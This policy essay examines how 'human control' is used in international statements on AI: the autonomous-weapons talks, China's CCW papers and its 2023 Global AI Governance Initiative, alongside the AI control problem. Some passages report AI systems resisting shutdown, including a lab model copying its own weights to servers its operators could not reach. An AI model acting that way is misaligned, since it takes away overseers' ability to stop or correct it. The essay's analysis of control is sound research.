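# "AI under human control" in international statements on advanced AI

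## Control over a decision and control over a system

International statements on artificial intelligence (AI) regularly call for human control, in two forms that sound alike: "humans must control the decision to fire" and "AI must remain under human control". The first is control over a decision, which means that a person makes or approves a particular choice, such as whether to fire. Diplomats have discussed human control over the use of weapons since 2013. The second is control over a system, which is wider and means that people can direct, correct, suspend or shut down an AI system, whatever it is deciding. Governments, scientists and summits have called for this since 2021, and prominently since 2023.

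A machine can meet either demand without meeting the other. *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler, 2014) describes air and missile defences with automatic modes, which many countries use to keep a salvo of missiles from overwhelming a ship or base. In these modes nobody approves each shot, but the crew still chooses the mode, supervises the system and can switch it off. The crew therefore controls the system but not the decision to fire at a particular missile.

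For the reverse case, imagine an AI model that recommends targets to a military staff and has no link to any weapon. An officer checks each recommendation and gives every order to fire. Suppose the model has also copied itself onto computers that its operators cannot reach, and keeps running after they try to shut it down. A human would still decide on every shot, but nobody would control the system. Researchers have seen a rough version of this copying in the laboratory, where one model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers when it had the chance, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

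### Autonomous weapons and the CCW

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Simple examples have existed for years, such as the sensor-fused shell, which the British campaign group Article 36 described in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). After a crew fires the shell over an area, its sensors search for an object that matches a programmed pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the shell strikes the first match. The commander chooses the area and the moment but has no further say over what the shell hits, which could be a tractor or a school bus that matches the pattern.

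Governments and campaigners disagree about how much human involvement stops a weapon from counting as autonomous. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, a draft by government experts, describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target parameters beforehand, so the shell would qualify. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), instead defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. This definition settles part of the argument in advance, because it covers only weapons that already lack adequate control. The experts' wording leaves open whether people can adequately control a weapon that picks its own targets.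 China has proposed a still narrower category of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

The main forum for this argument is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties (Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026). States add protocols to the treaty to ban or restrict particular weapons. In a paper addressed to these states, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) calls for early action on autonomous weapons and cites the protocol that prohibited blinding lasers before their use became widespread.

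The CCW states took up the issue of autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then handed the subject to a formal group of governmental experts. The group adopts its conclusions by consensus, so negotiators have good reason to look for wording that everyone can accept, since one government can hold up a text. In November 2026 the states agreed to open a path towards international rules, as The New Indian Express reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

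### How "meaningful human control" entered the debate

The phrase "human control" was already in use. In 2010 experts meeting in Berlin warned of "the loss of human control" over lethal force and the conduct of war, and the US Department of Defense used "human control" in a 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" in response to a British promise.

On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The following month, Article 36 compared that promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note in *Killer Robots* (2013). The ministry had written that a drone that reports possible targets to a supervisor was "only a small technical step" from one that fires based on its own sensors. It considered such firing legal if the controlling system properly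 assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36 pointed out that a person always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. A promise of "human control" that meant only this would therefore rule out very little.

The group asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and listed three minimum requirements:

- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for proposing a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon.
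- Action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

In a later paper for CCW delegates, Article 36 (2016) listed the functions at issue as identifying a target, selecting it and applying force to it. The group based its choice of "individual attacks" on international humanitarian law, which requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to verify its target and to cancel it in certain circumstances. If a single "attack" could spread over a whole region and last for weeks, a commander could approve it once and leave everything after that to the machine. The group tied control to the individual attack to keep the legal meaning of "attack" from broadening as weapons became more independent.

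Article 36 justified the word "meaningful" with two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. Something more is therefore necessary, and governments would have to specify what it is when they define "meaningful". The group described the term as a space for negotiation and accepted that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would have left the same question to answer.

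Human Rights Watch (2013) took up the phrase at the CCW in November 2013, calling for meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions". Many states welcomed the idea at the first expert meeting in May 2014, while others wanted further study. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament institute, examines the phrase's appeal. Governments with little technical expertise could use it. It described an aim that most of them might share, keeping some control over all weapons, and did not require them to predict the technology. It also fitted existing law, which already relies on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering".

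It also helped that governments could read the phrase in different ways. UNIDIR noted that for some people control meant an operator who takes every critical decision, including the decision to attack a given target, while for others good design and reliable performance could provide enough control without an operator involved in each attack. A state that wanted a ban and a state that was building such weapons could both endorse the term as long as it was left undefined. A strict definition could also rule out too much. Large numbers of existing, uncontroversial weapons would have failed one minimum standard proposed at the May 2014 meeting.

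States still disagreed at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to a UN transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Russia called human control an important element of compliance with the law and wanted states to decide for themselves what forms it should take. Austria wanted humans to always remain in control and pressed for negotiations on a protocol.

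The UNIDIR researchers also noticed that people were leaving out what the control was over. They printed the phrase with a blank, "Meaningful Human Control over ______?", and suggested filling it with weapon systems, the critical functions of weapons or individual attacks. All three concern the use of force, and the Red Cross still refers to "meaningful human control over the use of force" in ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026). An endnote in Article 36's 2013 memo had already explained that its concern was with turning autonomous systems into weapons, not with civilian applications of the technology. Applying the phrase to AI in general therefore gives it a use that its inventors had set aside.

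Control over a system plays a small part in the weapons debate. Article 36 thought some ability to stop a weapon might be necessary if it operates over a longer period, because the information behind the original decision goes out of date. In this case, the ability to stop the weapon supports control over the decision about the attack. More recent military writing gives control over a system a larger role. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) broadly defines meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene in them.

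### The control problem in AI research

AI researchers took up the subject of control well before the CCW did, and for a different reason. They worry that people will build a capable machine, find that it pursues the wrong aim, and be unable to correct or stop it. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 remark in which Alan Turing touched on this worry. Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but expected humans, as a species, to feel humbled even so.

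Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, explained why the power switch might not be enough. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with programs that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it, and Wiener thought it had then escaped its maker's "completely effective control". The program could only play checkers, but its maker no longer understood how it reached its moves. Wiener thought the same loss of understanding would matter a great deal in faster machines doing more serious work.

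To stop a machine, people need a way to intervene and the information that it is time to do so. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which patients' muscles may be sound but they cannot stand because they do not sense their body's position. With a machine that works faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently once the machine is running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

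He applied the point to war as well. A learning machine that controlled missile launches would have to train on war games, and if the scoring rules did not match the country's actual goals, the machine might choose a strategy that counted as a win even though the country did not survive. Requiring a person to press the launch button would not fix this if that person relied on the machine's advice.

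In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good made an extreme version of the argument, which *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) quotes. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because it makes human control depend on the machine's cooperation.

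The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote a book about the problem, *Human Compatible: AI and the Problem of Control* (2019). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises Russell's argument that the central difficulty is ensuring that a machine's objectives agree with human values, rather than intelligence itself. Researchers call a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such a system might resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goal. Even without any wish to survive, it may resist because it cannot finish its task once switched off.

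People must be able to correct an AI system for as long as it runs, including through decisions that nobody reviews one by one, so this worry can't be divided into separate cases like individual attacks. With an attack, a person can approve the strike at a given moment, and a lawyer can later ask whether the approval was informed.

### Loss of control and human oversight

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives two influential definitions. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review, defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to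 "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The European wording covers more. If a company cannot shut down a model for a day and then succeeds, it has lost control under the European definition but probably not under the scientists' definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared many definitions and found no consensus on whether control can return, or on how capable a system must be before anyone can lose control of it. They instead proposed degrees of loss of control, from deviations that are easy to contain up to permanent catastrophe. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that the term technically covers events as small as a chatbot getting round one of its own safety restrictions.

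Military readers may give "loss of control" another meaning. Stix and colleagues found that in American defence documents it can mean that an adversary has gained control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, in which case the weapon is still under human control. A diplomat from the weapons talks and an AI researcher could therefore both sign a statement against loss of control and have different events in mind.

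Human oversight, the usual term in civilian AI texts, means that people supervise an AI system. They watch what it does, understand it well enough to notice a fault, and often step in. Oversight and control can exist separately, though some writers use the words as synonyms. An inspector who reads a system's logs but has no authority to stop it has oversight without control. An engineer who can switch the system off but cannot see what it is doing may not know when to do so, like Wiener's factory owner.

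### Five questions for every text

Chin and colleagues note that most writing on loss of control never defines control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This is broader than control over AI systems, because people could lose it if AI disrupted something they depend on, such as the food supply, even if no machine took charge of anything. They add that control is always relative to somebody and to some level. A government may firmly control an AI system that the people subject to it cannot influence at all. An official statement on human control therefore needs answers to five questions.

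1. What should people control: a decision, a weapon, an AI model, or AI as a whole?
2. Who should have the control: an operator, a company, a government, or humanity in general?
3. Who bears the duty to make sure of it?
4. By what means should they do so: approval of each action, monitoring, testing, an off switch?
5. What legal force does the statement have?

Lord Astor, for example, promised that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". "Operation" might cover the launch, the patrol and the shot. Another minister repeated the promise in a June 2013 debate, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), and explained that a few defensive systems could operate in automatic mode but that a person always set the parameters. So the government considered the promise kept even when nobody approved the individual shot. It made a stronger commitment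 for planned offensive systems, saying that none would be able to attack targets without involving a human.

The sentence identifies the controller only as "human", which could mean a pilot, a commander or the engineer who set the parameters, and it specifies no means of control. The duty falls on the British government because a minister spoke for it. Companies took on no duty, and Article 36 urged the government to tell them that fully autonomous weapons were incompatible with British policy.

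The promise was a statement of policy in Parliament, so a later government could drop it without breaking a treaty or a statute. The government declined to call for an international ban because it considered existing humanitarian law sufficient, and it did not commit to telling Parliament before deploying an autonomous weapon.

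## China's papers on autonomous weapons, 2016 to 2022

China explained its position on autonomous weapons in four papers to the CCW, dated December 2016, April 2018, December 2021 and August 2022. At first it rejected the phrase "meaningful human control", and it ended up using its own, "always under human control". The papers are proposals and statements of position, so they are not binding. China asked for much the same thing for AI in general in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, so the papers' wording is relevant beyond the weapons talks.

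### 2016: a demand for a strict definition

*The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review* (2016) says that most states denied that lethal autonomous weapons existed. China wanted states to agree on a definition of these weapons before anything else. It also asked for an equally strict definition of the role people should play, and objected to using "vague concepts" such as human judgement or meaningful human control instead.

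The complaint had some basis, because Article 36 had deliberately left governments to negotiate what its phrase meant. But insisting on a definition first also delays everything that depends on it, and the CCW can adopt a definition only by consensus.

In its 2016 paper, China doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians and considered them incapable of proportionate decisions, in which a commander weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. It also expected difficulty in holding anyone accountable for their use. China thought states' existing legal reviews of new weapons would not be enough, because the reviews differ from state to state and their findings are not binding. It expected the weapons to make war cheaper and therefore more frequent. For these reasons, it supported a binding protocol on their use, similar to the one on blinding lasers.

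### 2018: five features

The April 2018 paper contains the definition that China has used ever since. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quoted its five features, and the 2022 paper repeats them almost word for word:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries a large enough charge, or some other means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while the weapon carries out its task.
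3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing ("indiscriminate effect" in 2018): the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. Evolution: the weapon learns by itself from its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what people expected.

"Evolution" is the least familiar of these. Kania (2020), in *"AI weapons" in Chinese military innovation*, took it to mean a system that keeps learning while it operates, not only before its release. An enemy could exploit this by feeding the weapon misleading experience.

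Other governments were also looking towards future machines and discussed similar properties that month. According to the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), delegations talked about a "stop button" and about self-learning that might let a machine redefine its targets. They also discussed whether a weapon with a manual override belonged in the talks. Some thought the talks did not cover existing weapons, while others thought the weapons in question already existed.

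On 13 April 2018, a few days after releasing the paper, the Chinese delegation said it wanted a CCW protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of groups seeking a ban, welcomed China as one of four new countries on its list of supporters, bringing the total to 26. As Kania noted, the delegation stressed that the ban would cover only use, which would leave every state free to develop and build the weapons. Also on 13 April, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The April paper had not repeated the 2016 call for a binding protocol.

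### 2021: "under human control"

China submitted its next paper on 13 December 2021, at the treaty's sixth review conference. Its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called the paper the country's first proposal to regulate military uses of AI (Xinhua, 2021). The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers military AI as a whole. It does not define autonomous weapons or propose to ban any.

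The ministry wrote that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". It made human control an absolute requirement, but asked only for efforts to ensure suspension. It did not explain which weapon systems are "relevant" or what counts as control.

The sentence appears under technological security, alongside the reliability of AI and the protection of its data, rather than under law and ethics. This suggests the ministry saw control largely as something engineers build into a weapon. Elsewhere it asked countries to treat humans as the "final subject of responsibility" and to keep "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life, but it did not ask that a person approve each attack.

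The Next Web (2021) correctly objected that the paper did not restrict machines that choose targets and fire at them autonomously. An air defence system in automatic mode would meet the paper's requirement for human control, because its crew can switch it off, even though they do not approve its shots. Although the paper was about weapons, China was asking for control over a system, and a Chinese ethics code for AI had made a similar demand three months earlier.

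### 2022: unacceptable and acceptable weapons

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed using the same five features to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states would prohibit, from "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate.

Under China's test, a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable. China wrote that weapons "with all of the five characteristics" are clearly "anti-human" and that states could consider a treaty to prohibit them, again citing blinding lasers, but it made no such proposal for weapons with only four. China left the list open, writing that the basic characteristics "include but [are] not limited to" these five, but if a weapon must have every feature on the list, adding a sixth would narrow the ban further. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako,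 a researcher at Cambridge University, also reads the features as cumulative and finds the test unchanged in China's contributions through 2025.

China said that acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but are "always under human control". By this it meant that forces can use the weapons in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way, that people can suspend them at any time, and that they comply with the basic principles of humanitarian law, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions. Each country would decide for itself how to put this into practice.

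A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose that its software picks the target and begins the dive without human approval, but that the operator can recall it until shortly before impact. Suppose also that the munition is lethal, that nobody intervenes during the flight, that it attacks whatever it finds, and that it learns in ways its makers did not foresee. The ban would still not cover it, because the operator could have stopped it. That is true even if the operator is not watching, or does not know enough about the target to see that a recall is necessary. Kania pointed out in 2018 that a failsafe for shutting down a malfunctioning weapon would be enough to take it outside the definition.

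Although the munition escapes the ban, it must still meet other conditions to be acceptable. If it attacks whatever it finds, it breaks the condition on humanitarian law. A version that reliably picks out enemy vehicles would meet that condition, but its operator must also be able to suspend it "at any time", and an enemy could prevent that by jamming the radio link. According to the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, some delegations in 2018 had asked for less, a link to the chain of command that could be intermittent. Under the Chinese test, a munition with a jammed link would be neither acceptable nor clearly unacceptable.

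The sensor-fused shell also falls between the acceptable and unacceptable categories. The crew cannot call it back after firing, so it does not count as acceptable. But it attacks only what matches its programmed pattern and learns nothing, so it lacks two of the features that define an unacceptable weapon. China could answer that the shell is automatic and not autonomous, but it asked the experts to draw that distinction and did not do so itself.

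By 2022, six years after calling for a strict definition of the human role, China had defined only weapons that operate with no human involvement at all. For other weapons it used the terms "human control" and "necessary human-machine interaction", which are no stricter than "meaningful human control", the phrase it had rejected. Mako writes that China wants autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control", but this is hard to reconcile with the 2016 paper, and China wrote "human control" without "meaningful" in the 2021 and 2022 papers.

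### Would the ban cover anything?

Critics argue that China drew its definition so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. Kania observed that no military appears to want a weapon that its own operators can never stop, so banning such weapons would not constrain anyone. She added that the law of war already forbids a weapon with the indiscriminate effects China describes, because it would inherently violate the duty to distinguish between soldiers and civilians.

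The Chinese military's 2011 dictionary supports this criticism. It defines an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that works as defined distinguishes its targets and so does not kill regardless of target, which means the ban does not cover it.

China's intentions are harder to establish. Kania called its position strategic ambiguity, because China could side with the supporters of a ban, put pressure on democratic militaries that are more sensitive to public opinion, and keep its own options open. Her explanation fits the swarm contest and the limit to "use only", but China's military secrecy makes it difficult to test. Kania thought the Chinese military was unlikely to release fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, because it favours centralised control and is reluctant to give even its own soldiers much independence.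 She judged it more relaxed about a human "on the loop", who supervises a weapon, than about one "in the loop", who takes part in each decision. If she is right, China may have been sincere in what it wrote about human control, and had in mind a supervisor who could stop the weapon. The United States, Russia, Israel, France and the United Kingdom had all rejected proposals for a ban by then, so even a very narrow ban was more than they would accept.

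One reason China gave in its 2022 paper was that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences. It listed the steps of an attack as observation, orientation, decision and action, and argued that a weapon that performs some of them by itself will not necessarily kill indiscriminately. A drone that only collects intelligence, for example, may be highly autonomous without raising any humanitarian concern.

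The other reason is that the technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. China worried that a broad ban could restrict their peaceful use. It also argued that a wider discussion would draw more objections from states and make it harder to agree on anything. In 2018 it had likewise warned against "pre-set premises" that might impede the development of AI.

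These reasons justify narrowing a ban, but not this much. States could exempt reconnaissance drones and still prohibit weapons that choose and attack people without human approval. A rule on how armies use force would not need to cover civilian software either. The blinding lasers protocol, which China uses as its model, bans a type of weapon without restricting industrial or medical lasers. The argument about negotiation is stronger, because the CCW works by consensus and several major powers oppose a ban.

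*Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) describes China's definition as setting "an extremely high threshold" for regulation, in a passage reproduced in the online post *China's position on autonomous weapons*. The Chinese delegates interviewed for the study disagreed. They thought rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. They may well be right, but a weapon without oversight would meet only part of the definition. It would also have to be unstoppable, kill regardless of target and outgrow its makers' expectations.

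China has since made its support for a treaty conditional. It said in the CCW that it would back a binding instrument once states share an understanding of the definition and "conditions are ripe", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*.

### The definition without the killing

Without lethality and indiscriminate killing, China's definition describes a system that carries out its whole task without human intervention or control, that nobody can stop, and that teaches itself unexpected capabilities. This is close to what AI researchers mean by a system out of control. The European Union's code of practice defines loss of control as losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and people could neither direct nor shut down this system. Its "evolution" also resembles that of Norbert Wiener's checkers program, which learned to beat the man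 who wrote it.

A reader of *China's position on autonomous weapons* noticed the likeness and objected that the law would cover nothing anyone would try to build, except a superintelligence too powerful to stop. This is a fair objection to a weapons treaty, but it matters less for AI safety, because researchers fear that somebody will build such a machine by accident.

China describes a device that has no means of termination once it starts, while AI researchers worry more about a system that has an off switch and resists its use. China's definition leaves out the system's aims, which are central to research on control. "Evolution" is also vague when applied to software. Another commenter on the post asked how the term would apply to AI agents that keep an external memory or learn from a few examples. China encouraged states to work out more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

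The papers resemble later statements on AI, but they do not show that weapons diplomacy influenced those statements. China mentioned no research on controlling AI in the 2022 paper, and the concerns behind the three features are much older than the CCW talks. States discussed stop buttons and self-learning machines in Geneva in 2018 and did not need a Chinese source to do so. China's ethics code also called for human control of AI before the December 2021 paper called for human control of weapons, which is evidence against the idea having simply passed from weapons to AI.

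Wording could still have passed in either direction between China's texts on autonomous weapons and its texts on AI in general, because the same officials handled both. In November 2022, Li Song presented a general paper on AI ethics to a meeting of the CCW states and spoke of keeping AI "safe, reliable, controllable", as Xinhua (2022) reported. *Working paper* (2025) later listed both that paper and the 2021 weapons paper among China's proposals on military AI.

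## The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and the origin of its wording

Eleven months after presenting its 2022 ethics paper to a meeting of arms-control diplomats, China put much of the same content before a larger audience. On 18 October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting on China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, then asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text to the General Assembly, where it became document A/78/565. In his covering note, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023), he listed five agenda items for it, which cover information technology for development, science and innovation, information security, cybercrime and the treaty on biological weapons, but not the CCW.

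### What the Initiative asks for

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), in the official English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes eleven proposals, many of them about relations between states. Under these proposals, countries should respect each other's sovereignty when they supply AI products, and should not use AI to spread disinformation or interfere in each other's affairs. All countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, its usual terms for American-led restrictions on technology. It also wants developing countries to have more say and more help, and supports UN talks on an international institution to govern AI.

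China also wants tests that grade AI by risk, laws to protect privacy, and ethical reviews. It says developers should avoid discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. It wants countries to work together to keep AI out of the hands of terrorists and criminal groups, and to share AI technologies under open-source terms.

The Initiative mentions human control once, in its fifth proposal. It also has a single sentence on military AI, which asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" towards it. China had demanded human control of weapons in a December 2021 paper. The sentence on military AI repeats that paper's first demand, for prudence, almost word for word, so the drafters very probably worked from it. They left out the paper's demand for human control and its call to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage.

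China does not seem to read the general clause on control as covering weapons, although one could argue that it does, since arms makers develop AI and the clause makes no exception for them. In its 2025 submission on military AI under General Assembly resolution 79/239, China sums up the Initiative's military content as a prudent and responsible attitude. It then states human control of weapon systems separately, as one of its specific demands. In November 2025 China also reused the Initiative as its contribution to a UN panel on science and technology for development, a civilian forum.

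### The control clause

The clause appears in a sentence that calls on developers ("R&D entities") to improve the explainability and predictability of AI, make data more authentic and accurate, "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and build trustworthy technologies that people can review, monitor and trace.

This is a demand for control over a system, because it applies to AI as a whole and doesn't mention any particular decision. It describes the controller only as "human". The Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, uses 人类, which usually means humankind, so the controller could be a user, a company or a state.

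The duty falls on the organisations that research and develop AI. AGORA's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the whole Initiative as applying mainly to the private sector. That classification fits this clause better than the rest of the Initiative, which mostly addresses states. The clause places no duty on the businesses and public offices that run AI after its release. If a hospital buys an AI system and lets it order drugs, for example, the clause does not address the hospital's staff, who are best placed to stop it.

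In the preceding proposal, the Initiative recommends open-source release, which widens this gap. Once developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can run a copy, and the developers cannot switch that copy off. The person who runs it may still control it, but the developers can no longer ensure that anyone does.

The Initiative does not specify how developers should keep AI under control. The other demands in the sentence are mostly about information. Explanations, monitoring and tracing help people see what a system is doing, or find out later what it did, but they do not stop it. The sentence therefore provides for information about a system without specifying a means of acting on it, which is the opposite of the ataxia in Wiener's comparison, where the muscles work but sensory feedback is missing.

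The Initiative also doesn't say what developers should do if they cannot meet the demand. They can "improve" explainability gradually, but "ensure" and "always" do not allow for partial success. A company that cannot reliably control its model might conclude that it should not release the model, or should not have built it, but the Initiative states neither conclusion. It sets no penalty and does not ask any government to enforce it. It introduces its proposals with the words "we would like to suggest", and Zhang sent it to the UN "for your reference".

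### The same words in a domestic ethics code

In Chinese, the control clause reads 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下. This sixteen-character clause appears word for word in an ethics code, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布*, that China's National New Generation AI Governance Specialist Committee issued on 25 September 2021. Shen reported in *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* that the committee belongs to the science ministry, which set it up in February 2019. The code applies to any person or organisation that manages, develops, supplies or uses AI.

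In the code, the clause comes at the end of a paragraph headed "ensure controllability and trustworthiness". The paragraph first gives people full power to make their own decisions. They may accept or refuse an AI service, leave an interaction with AI at any time, and suspend the operation of an AI system at any time (随时中止). CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, uses "terminate" instead of "suspend". The Chinese verb means to stop something partway, not necessarily permanently.

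The code is therefore more specific than the Initiative about what human control involves. People can refuse to use an AI system, stop interacting with it, and suspend its operation. The code also combines the two kinds of control, covering decisions through the power to make one's own and systems through the right to suspend them. The Initiative keeps the conclusion of the code's paragraph but omits the rights that lead up to it.

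Several of these rights look like consumer protection, since refusing a service or leaving an interaction applies to apps rather than weapons. Shen reported that the code emphasised users' rights and suited the government's effort to rein in large technology companies. Under later articles, suppliers should give users a simple way to opt out of AI functions, monitor their systems, and be ready to help others intervene in them. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German think tank MERICS, told Shen that the code showed the Chinese state was thinking seriously about long-term changes "from social alienation to existential risks". But the code never mentions systems that resist being stopped, and a right to suspend such a system would be of little use to its users. CSET noted that the code also specifies no means of enforcement and no punishment for breaking it.

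Two Chinese texts from 2019 come close to the clause without containing it. The committee's governance principles of 17 June 2019, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), do not mention human control. Under their fifth principle, headed "secure and controllable" (安全可控), AI systems should gradually become 可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖 (able to be reviewed, monitored, traced and trusted). The Initiative has these four adjectives in the same order, directly after the control clause. The 2021 code has a longer list of six, so the Initiative's control clause resembles the code, while its list of adjectives matches the 2019 principles. The principles end with a call to study the risks of more advanced AI and to ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. The Initiative repeats this call with a slightly different ending.

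The other text, a draft pledge by China's AI industry alliance, is closer in substance. DigiChina (2019), a Stanford translation project, published it in English in June 2019. The alliance explained that "secure/safe and controllable" meant humans must be able to supervise a system and promptly take it over, to avoid the harm of "loss of system control". So Chinese companies and institutes were discussing human control over AI systems more than two years before China's diplomats demanded it for weapons in the 2021 paper.

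### From the code to the Initiative

Li Song presented that weapons paper to the CCW states on 13 December 2021. According to Huanqiu's *中国就规范人工智能军事应用发声!* (2021), a Chinese news report, he asked countries to ensure that AI weapons remain 永远处于人类控制之下 ("forever under human control"). The ethics code has the same phrase with 始终 ("throughout" or "from beginning to end") instead of 永远 ("forever"). The surrounding words follow the 2019 principles. Li spoke of coordinating development with governance, making AI more secure, reliable and controllable, and building the capacity to assess and manage its safety. Li, a weapons diplomat, was by then using the vocabulary of domestic AI policy, though he also said that the paper drew on years of discussion in the CCW.

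The closest model for the Initiative's clause is the ethics paper that Li submitted in November 2022, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), which AGORA reproduces. It calls on governments to require "R&D entities" to "ensure that AI is always under the control of humans". Its section on research and development covers the same topics as the matching chapter of the 2021 code (self-discipline, transparency, data quality and bias) and lists the same five qualities for data: completeness, timeliness, consistency, standardisation and accuracy.

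In the code, the control clause applied to everyone who deals with AI. The 2022 paper applied it to developers instead and said governments should require them to ensure control. The Initiative also applied the clause to developers but dropped the requirement from governments.

The 2022 sentence on control also calls on developers to avoid "premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences", a phrase from the December 2021 weapons paper. China thus combined wording from a weapons text and a domestic code in one sentence of a civilian paper, which it submitted to a weapons forum. It presented the paper as a follow-up to the weapons paper, based on its own policies and on "useful international experience". The Initiative kept the clause on control but left out the one on premature use, which had at least called for developers to hold back in some cases.

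Zhang had brought the two subjects even closer together on 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first open meeting on AI. China Daily reported that the other speakers included Secretary-General António Guterres, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), the ambassador warned against AI becoming "a runaway wild horse" and set out five principles. Under the second, "safety and controllability", he asked the international community to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur", that "autonomous machine killing does not occur", and that mankind can "press the stop button at critical moments".

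These demands appear together, but they are different. A system with a stop button can still kill autonomously, as air defences in automatic mode can. The first demand is the vaguest, because a risk "beyond human control" could be an AI system that nobody can stop, or a chain of events, such as a market panic, that people start with AI and cannot contain. The stop button is a weaker safeguard than the one in the 2021 code, which lets people suspend a system at any time, not only at critical moments.

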